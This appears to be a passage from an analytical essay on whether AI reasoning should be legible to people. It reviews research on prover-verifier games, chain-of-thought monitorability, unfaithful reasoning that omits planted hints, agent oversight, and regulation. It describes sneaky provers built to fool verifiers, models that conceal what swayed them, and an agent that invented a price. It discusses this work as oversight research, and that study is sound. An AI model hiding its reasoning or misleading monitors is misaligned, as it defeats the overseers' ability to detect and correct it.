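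The helpful prover's solutions, by contrast, became easier to judge from round to round. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the original model's solutions, and far more of them were correct.

People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but this result comes from a flawed pilot study. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments.

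The main test gave people 45 seconds to follow a solution, so it measured how quickly they could check one more than whether they could check it at all. Someone with an hour might have followed solutions that these people could not.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the accuracies at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other, so training for checkability doubled the error rate.

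Kirchner and colleagues think this estimate may be too pessimistic, because their prover had to find the answer and present it in the same text. A mathematician usually tries ideas on scrap paper, then writes a clean proof. They proposed splitting the work in a similar way, with one model solving the problem by any method and another turning the result into a readable solution.

Kim and Lee built such a system. They first trained a solver for correctness alone, then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work to convince a small verifier without changing the final answer. A sneaky translator tried to convince the verifier of wrong answers. Their definition of completeness differs accordingly, requiring the verifier to accept every correct solution but not requiring the prover to be right on every problem.

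The table gives the accuracy on 1,024 test problems. In the coupled method, which follows Kirchner and colleagues, one model both solves and explains.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Coupled method | 22.3% |

The legibility tax almost disappeared, but the translator could hardly have lost much accuracy, because its instructions included the solver's final answer and required it to end with that answer. It did so 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test the harder question of whether people could easily check its explanations.

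One of Kim and Lee's examples raises doubts about whether the trained translator's answers are easy to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds of training, the translator calculates that the library lent 126 books today, then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps but answers 126. Kim and Lee describe the first solution as shorter and more direct, but a reader has to do the missing addition to tell which of the two is right.

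The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably also exaggerates the benefit of separating the two jobs. The coupled model had no scratch work before its final solution, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its poor accuracy. They had also changed several details of the original method. They tested both approaches on only one set of school problems and with small models, including a solver built on Llama 2, which dates from 2023. The decoupled method also has to write every solution twice, which takes extra computation.

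### A clear solution can hide how the model found it

Suppose a model has to split 8,051 into two factors. It could try one divisor after another until it reaches 83, or it could remember the answer from its training data. A translator can present the result elegantly in either case:

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Anyone can check this proof that the factors are right, but it doesn't show whether the model tried dozens of divisors or relied on memory. The proof has to connect the problem to the answer, and many different proofs can do that.

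Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, but their training doesn't require the reasons to match. Rudin's objection to explaining a black box with a second model applies here.

The difference is harmless when people can verify the answer themselves, as with the factors of 8,051, but it matters when nobody can. In the loan task that Farquhar and colleagues used to test MONA, a translator could justify a refusal by citing the applicant's weak cash flow when the solver had relied on nationality. The explanation might be accurate about the cash flow and still conceal why the system refused the loan. A decoupled system can therefore meet a requirement for checkable answers without meeting one for legible strategies.

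### Keeping written reasoning in one language

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text helps the model reach its answer, so it may reveal more about the process than a solution written afterwards. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares the same small model with this reasoning turned on and off. Its accuracy was 77.1% with reasoning and 53.0% without, and the reasoning made its output 4.5 times as long. The extra length comes from writing out any reasoning at all, and that reasoning may still be hard to read.

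The Chinese company DeepSeek ran into this problem when it trained R1-Zero, a model rewarded for correct answers in a set format. DeepSeek left the reasoning unconstrained because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

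For the next model, R1, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, added a language-consistency reward:

reward = words in the target language / all words

Besides rewarding correct answers, DeepSeek rewarded the model for the share of its words in the target language. If 80 of 100 words are in English and English is the target, this reward is 0.8. In a test on a smaller model, performance stayed about the same in math and fell slightly in programming. But this was a weak requirement, since a text can consist entirely of English words and still make no sense.

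*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that the models Magistral and MAI-Thinking-1 also use such rewards to stop their reasoning from switching languages. How much accuracy a model loses this way depends partly on which language the reader needs. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on problems in many languages. Adding a reward like DeepSeek's made it reason in the user's language more often but lowered its accuracy, especially in languages with little training text. Starting the reasoning with a word in the user's language, such as "Sawa" for Swahili, had a similar benefit and lowered accuracy only slightly.

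*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues that found the same trade-off when instructions told models which language to use. It also cites Tam and colleagues, who found that reasoning in the user's language lowered performance on difficult reasoning tasks but improved it on questions about local culture. An English-speaking auditor may therefore get readable reasoning with little loss of accuracy, while a Swahili-speaking auditor may have to accept more wrong answers.

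### Grading legibility and coverage

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed a broader test of readable reasoning. Monitorability means how well someone who reads a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour. They measure two parts of it, each on a scale from 0 to 4:

- Legibility: whether the user can follow the reasoning without help. Reasoning in a different language from the question scores 0.
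- Coverage: whether the text contains all the steps that the user would need to reach the same answer.

Suppose a question in English asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A full derivation in German scores 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" scores 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it doesn't explain where the 25 came from.

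Emmons and his colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade five models on difficult questions. They included only correct answers, so that confused reasoning on failed questions would not lower the scores. The table gives the averages as percentages of the maximum score.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
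| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

These scores suggest that the leading models of 2025 usually reasoned in readable language without much sacrifice. But the scores don't show how the models reasoned when they failed, or whether they could hide something on purpose. The researchers also did not test whether the text matched the model's internal calculation.

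A reader may be able to follow a model's reasoning without being able to tell which steps affected the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped models after each step of their reasoning and had them finish the problem 50 times from there. They counted a step as important if it made the model's eventual answer much more or less likely. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote, in similar words, that it might have made a mistake. The first of these steps did not change the chance of its eventual answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, because the model had found a wrong sign in the position of a point. Language models that judged steps by their text were far from accurate at identifying the important ones, especially in solutions that ended correctly.

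Emmons and his colleagues advise developers not to use their scores as a training goal. Rewarding reasoning for looking good can make it less informative.

### Accuracy and computation

In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a model loses when it is trained to reason in a way other models can follow. They cut off the model's reasoning partway and gave the first part to three "listener" models, which finished it. The original model earned more reward when more listeners reached its answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

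The researchers also tested whether the models' output disclosed what had influenced their answers. They added a hint such as "I think the answer is Option A" to a question. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the output mentioned the hint. The table averages the results over four sets of reasoning problems.

| Training | Qwen3: accuracy | Qwen3: mentions hint | Phi-4: accuracy | Phi-4: mentions hint |
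|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Listeners' agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Correctness only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| Each trained separately | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |

Models trained for the listeners alone scored 3.2 and 2.2 percentage points lower than the original models, and 5.9 and 5.3 points lower than models trained for correctness alone. The second comparison is the one behind the legibility tax. Combining both goals in one reward worked badly. The best compromise was to train the reasoning first and then train only the final answers, which left the models about 1 to 1.5 points behind correctness-only training. An AI grader also rated the resulting reasoning as more legible. Training for the two goals separately therefore narrowed the gap, although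 the models still had to find the answer and present it in the same text.

Readable reasoning may also take more computation, because shorter reasoning can leave out steps that a reader needs. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly. On graduate-level science questions, its combined score for legibility and coverage fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then trained it to make its reasoning more informative about its output, which recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, the same training recovered only 24% of the lost score and kept 72% of the reduction in length.

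*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 12 open models by how much their reasoning helped weaker ones. It gave two small models the beginning of a solution and recorded how often they could finish it correctly. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning, more accurate models tended to be less helpful, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came second to last in helpfulness, while Kimi-K2-Thinking was among the most accurate and came first. The correlation doesn't show how much accuracy a model would lose if it were trained to help weaker ones, because the models differed in many other ways and nobody had trained them to do this.

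GPT-OSS-120B ranked low in the test by Roytburg and colleagues, though Emmons and his colleagues gave it nearly perfect scores. Emmons and his colleagues assessed whether someone with the user's expertise could follow the reasoning, while Roytburg and colleagues used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters as readers. The same text can be clear to a physicist and useless to a weak monitoring program, so a legibility requirement would have to specify the reader.

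### What developers disclosed by late 2026

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. They looked for five kinds of information:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's design
- how readable the reasoning is
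- whether it reflects the model's actual calculation
- how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitoring system
- how much better monitors do when they can read the reasoning as well as see the model's actions

All three companies fully disclosed the last of these and only partly disclosed the other four. They also define and measure readability differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Google DeepMind reports legibility as Davies and Bearman propose, with a score from 0 to 4 like the one Emmons and colleagues use.

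The disclosures suggest that monitoring is becoming harder. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The model can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible. In a report on misbehaviour by some of its agents, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled to follow it.

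Davies and Bearman warn that competition may push developers towards models that reason internally instead of in text, since such designs could be faster and more capable. If so, requiring readable reasoning would also mean giving up those gains. None of the five kinds of information covers this sacrifice, and the experiments that measured a loss of accuracy used much smaller models than the ones these companies sell.

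## When a legibility requirement is worth its cost

In one experiment, a model trained to write checkable solutions reached 60% accuracy instead of 80%. Training with MONA also excludes good strategies that nobody understands. According to premise 5, such losses are smaller than what a legibility requirement protects. Testing this premise requires measuring the losses and the benefits in the same units.

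### What legibility protects besides accuracy

People who can follow a system can look for its errors, as the New York power engineers did, and can contest its decisions. Suppose a clerk records a loan applicant's debt as $40,000 instead of $4,000, and the lender turns her down. She can get the mistake corrected only if she learns that her debt counted against her.

Legibility also affects who can fairly be blamed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which holds when a system's behaviour leads back to a person who understood it and could have influenced it. A manager who approves an agent's plan she can't follow doesn't meet this condition, even though her approval is on record.

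Someone who can read a model may be able to predict what it will do in cases nobody has tried. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) used a formula for New York apartment prices that added $350,000 for every bathroom. They could see that the formula would badly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, so they made up such an apartment for their experiments.

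Much of this benefit goes to applicants, who gain the ability to contest the lender's decisions, while the lender bears the cost of a less accurate model. A lender that counts only its own losses may therefore reject a legible model that would be worth having overall. That is a reason to consider requiring legibility instead of leaving the choice to each company.

### A break-even test

A legibility requirement is worth its cost if:

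p × d × H > L + I

Here p is the chance that the system uses a harmful strategy on a given task, d is the share of harmful strategies that inspection catches in time, and H is the harm from one that gets through. L is the performance lost and I is the cost of inspection.

Suppose p is 0.001, d is 0.5 and H is 10,000. If a wrong answer costs 10 units, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 60% costs an average of 2 units per task. Inspection adds 1 unit, for a total of 3. The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances.

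| Situation | Benefit | Cost | Worth requiring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other safeguards | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Checks on results already catch 90% of cases | 0.5 | 3 | No |
| Limits on the system cap the harm at 1,000 | 0.5 | 3 | No |
| Inspection catches only 20% | 2 | 3 | No |

The second row is based on the assumption that inspection catches half of the cases that the checks on results miss. Even if it caught all of them, the benefit would be only 1. With these numbers, the requirement is worthwhile only if checks on results miss more than 60% of cases.

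Legible models often predict nearly as well as the best models on noisy tabular data with meaningful variables. In those cases, the accuracy lost by requiring legibility (L) is close to zero, so even a modest benefit would justify the requirement.

The number p is the hardest to estimate. If it is really 0.0001, the benefit in the first row falls to 0.5. Testing doesn't easily establish p, because a system with a p of 0.001 would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without a single harmful strategy. Estimating p would be even harder if the system behaved better during tests than in actual use.

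Inspectors also raise false alarms. If they reject 5% of good strategies and each rejection loses 20 units, the total loss rises from 3 to 4 units.

The value of d should include only the harmful strategies that people catch because the system is legible. If inspectors would have caught 40% anyway by looking at the system's inputs and outputs, legibility adds only 10 percentage points, and the benefit in the first row falls from 5 to 1. Experiments can test whether people notice more mistakes when they can see how a system works.

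### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments on this question. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but some people saw its formula and others saw only its output. The model used either two features or eight.

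In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so by that measure they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, even though everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The invented apartment's two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's estimate. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

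The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, but a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms essentially removed it. The researchers suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

The participants were laypeople paid between $1 and $2.50 for a single kind of task, so doctors or engineers might do better. But the researchers found the flaw using the same formula that failed to help the participants. They had studied the model in advance, looking for inputs that would break it, while the participants saw it applied to one apartment at a time. An expert audit before a system goes into use may therefore catch more flaws than asking every user to inspect every decision.

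### Explanations that make people agree

Experiments with explanations of AI advice have found a similar problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people who saw what each type of input contributed to an AI's advice followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations made people follow correct advice more often but did not significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice.

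Such help can raise people's accuracy without raising d. If an AI is right nine times out of ten, anything that makes people agree with it more will make them right more often, even if they catch none of its mistakes. So a study has to report results separately for the cases the AI got wrong.

Professionals can also rely too heavily on automated aids. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased AI's predictions and explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognize the bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 study in which flight crews cross-checked less when they had an automated aid, and a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer.

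*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared several ways of helping people check facts. Showing them the evidence the AI had found, but not its judgment, was the only method that made them more accurate when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. On items the AI judged correctly, their accuracy was 79.3% with the evidence and 61.5% without help.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top two answers helped people on the 46 questions the AI got right, but made no meaningful difference on the 76 it got wrong. When people instead answered parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers, the researchers did not find this imbalance between the two sets of questions.

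An explanation may also leave out what mattered. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) planted hints in questions given to 11 language models and found, in 9,154 trials, that the models' written reasoning often did not mention them. Telling the models to report any hints lowered their accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made them more likely to be swayed by the hints. The false-positive rate was 68.2%, so an inspector who relied on these reports would waste much of her time on false alarms.

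### Reviewing an agent's steps

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people reviewing Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that displays its plan, each action it takes and screenshots. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of those ten, the agent had made up a children's price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of the six users noticed.

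The researchers then tried three shorter summaries of the agent's work in another 12 sessions. A flowchart showed the steps the agent had taken, a written summary cited screenshots for its claims, and a checklist showed whether the result met each task requirement and what the agent had assumed.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 39% | 92% |
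| Text with citations | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist for the result | 65% | 100% |

People caught the fewest errors with the summary that focused most on process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. A sensible plan is weak evidence of a correct result, because the agent can carry out a step badly.

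The comparison is rough, since each summary came with different tasks and all participants worked for a large technology company. In the break-even example, catching 39% would be worth 3.9 and catching 65% would be worth 6.5, so either would justify a cost of 3. But these were accidental errors in web searches, and an agent that disguised a harmful step would probably be harder to catch.

In a third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full list of steps and tested the new display on 12 new people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, but their overall accuracy was about the same (77% against 73%). When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The checklist relied on the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed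 a green tick.

### Checking the result instead

In July 2026, an AI produced a result that people could trust without inspecting how the AI reached it. The result concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These maps turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can recover the input from the output.

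The counterexample turns three numbers x, y and z into three others:

a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from that output which input produced it. Anyone can check this by arithmetic. For the second input, for example, c is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

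The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that verifying the map is extremely quick. But he thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it, because more than 1,300 unwanted terms in the determinant have to vanish. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the map on July 20. Alpöge credited Claude Fable, an AI model, with helping to find it and Akhil Mathew with raising the question.

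Mathematicians did not work out why the map exists until after it was found. In Tao's version, the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three different linear factors, and any of the three can serve as the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. This explanation may help with related problems, such as the still-open two-dimensional case, but it did not make the counterexample more certain.

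Checking the result catches every error here, so in the break-even test, inspecting the AI's strategy would add no safety. Requiring that mathematicians be able to follow the search might have prevented the discovery.

### When the harm comes later

Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have such a check. Suppose a city uses an AI system to schedule repairs to its water mains. Spending falls by 10% in the first year, which looks like a success. Eight years later, pipes start to burst more often. By then the damage is expensive to undo, and engineers may be unable to tell whether the schedule, the weather or the age of the pipes caused it. They also have no agreed number of burst pipes that would count as a correct answer. Until the bursts increase, the city would be judging the system by spending, which is only a proxy objective.

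Late detection can make a legibility requirement worth its cost. With the numbers used above, the expected harm is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 per task. Suppose checks on results catch 90% of harmful strategies, but only after 80% of the harm has happened. The checks then prevent 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the expected harm, leaving 8.2 per task. An inspection that catches half of the harmful strategies in advance prevents another 4.1, which is more than the cost of 3.

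Inspection has to catch about 37% of harmful strategies to break even. If the rates from the web-browsing study carried over, the flowchart would barely meet that threshold and the checklist would easily exceed it. They may not carry over, because a reviewer can check an aquarium's prices in a minute but cannot check what a repair schedule will do in eight years.

Premise 5 is therefore most plausible where harm is severe and slow to appear, restricting the system's permissions can't easily limit it, and trained inspectors have shown that they catch more problems with a legible system than without one. The last condition is the least certain, because the experiments on people give little reason to assume that a readable process will be enough.

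### Fixed rules or judgment

An AI developer faces a related choice when it decides how a model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should act, contrasts giving a model clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgment and sound values that it can apply in context.

Anthropic mostly chose judgment over fixed rules for Claude, because people cannot foresee every situation and a rule can have bad effects in the ones they miss. In its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic grants that specific rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". It keeps fixed rules, which it calls hard constraints, for some especially high-stakes behaviour that Claude should never engage in.

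Choosing between rules and judgment resembles choosing between the shop manager's fixed guess and an estimate from data. A rule errs in the same way in every case it doesn't fit, while judgment can adapt but is harder to predict. The break-even test also favours rules for high-stakes behaviour, since a large H can justify forbidding some good actions.

A comment on the LessWrong post *Claude's new constitution* raises another advantage of rules. If a model that relies on judgment is caught lying to its developers, it can offer a complicated justification that some of the staff may accept, and the company might then fail to treat the lie as a warning. If the model had simply been trained to obey, the lie would have crossed a clear line and people could more easily have agreed on a response, which matters because catching a harmful strategy only helps if people act on it.

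In an article published by the University of Oxford, the legal scholar Yuval Shany describes Claude's constitution as a real contribution to transparency and accountability, even though much of it consists of broad principles. He says its definitions, examples and ranked priorities help outsiders interpret Claude's decisions. They give people a standard for judging what Claude does, but they don't show how it arrived at a particular answer. A hard constraint doesn't show that either, and someone can enforce it by looking only at the model's actions.

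### What laws and guidelines require

Some existing rules on explaining AI decisions require a reason for a decision, some require a record of what a system did, and a few come close to requiring a process that people can follow.

Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has given people rights over decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that significantly affect them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", demand that a human intervene, and contest the decision. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this law to the case of a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the credit company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It might be enough to tell her how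 different data would have changed the result, which a company could do even for a neural network that nobody can follow.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. Other articles require that high-risk systems keep logs, that the organizations using them can interpret their output, and that people can oversee and override them. Overseers must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

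Under the Act, these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. The GDPR is therefore the firmer basis for a complaint in late 2026.

American federal law has no general counterpart to these rights, but it has a strong one for loans. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that rejects an applicant must give her the specific main reasons if she asks. The official commentary on the regulation says the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she had lived at her address for too short a time. She can therefore learn which main factors counted against her, but not enough to recalculate the decision.

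The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary framework for managing AI risks distinguishes between explaining how a system produced an output and explaining what that output means for the system's intended use.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an AI safety research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, comes closest to calling for a legible process. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. Under the legibility principle, people who run, use or are affected by an agent should be able to understand its plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. A separate principle, auditability, covers whether someone can reconstruct what the agent did. For example, a log of every file an agent deleted would make it auditable, but for the agent to be legible, people would also need to understand why it deleted them.

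| Source | What it requires | Kind of requirement | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Reason, with some account of the process | Binding |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Reason | Planned for August 2026, with a delay proposed for high-risk rules |
| AI Act, logging rules | Automatic logs from high-risk systems | Record | As above |
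| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit | Reason | Binding |
| Singapore Consensus | An understandable account of an agent's plans and reasoning | Legible process | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's hard constraints | No actions of certain kinds | Limit on behaviour | Company policy |

The companion report also warns that people who must approve too many of an agent's actions start approving them without checking. It recommends saving human decisions for steps that are risky, sensitive or hard to reverse. This concentrates inspection on the tasks where H in the break-even test is largest.

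Governments could fairly soon require companies to show a model's written reasoning. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that three of the four major providers he examined already disclose it in some form, though OpenAI offers only summaries. Anthropic and Google also attach cryptographic signatures to the reasoning so that their systems can detect changes to it. But Ansari cautions that current evidence does not establish that this text reflects the model's actual calculation, so even an unaltered copy may be a poor guide to how the model reached its answer.
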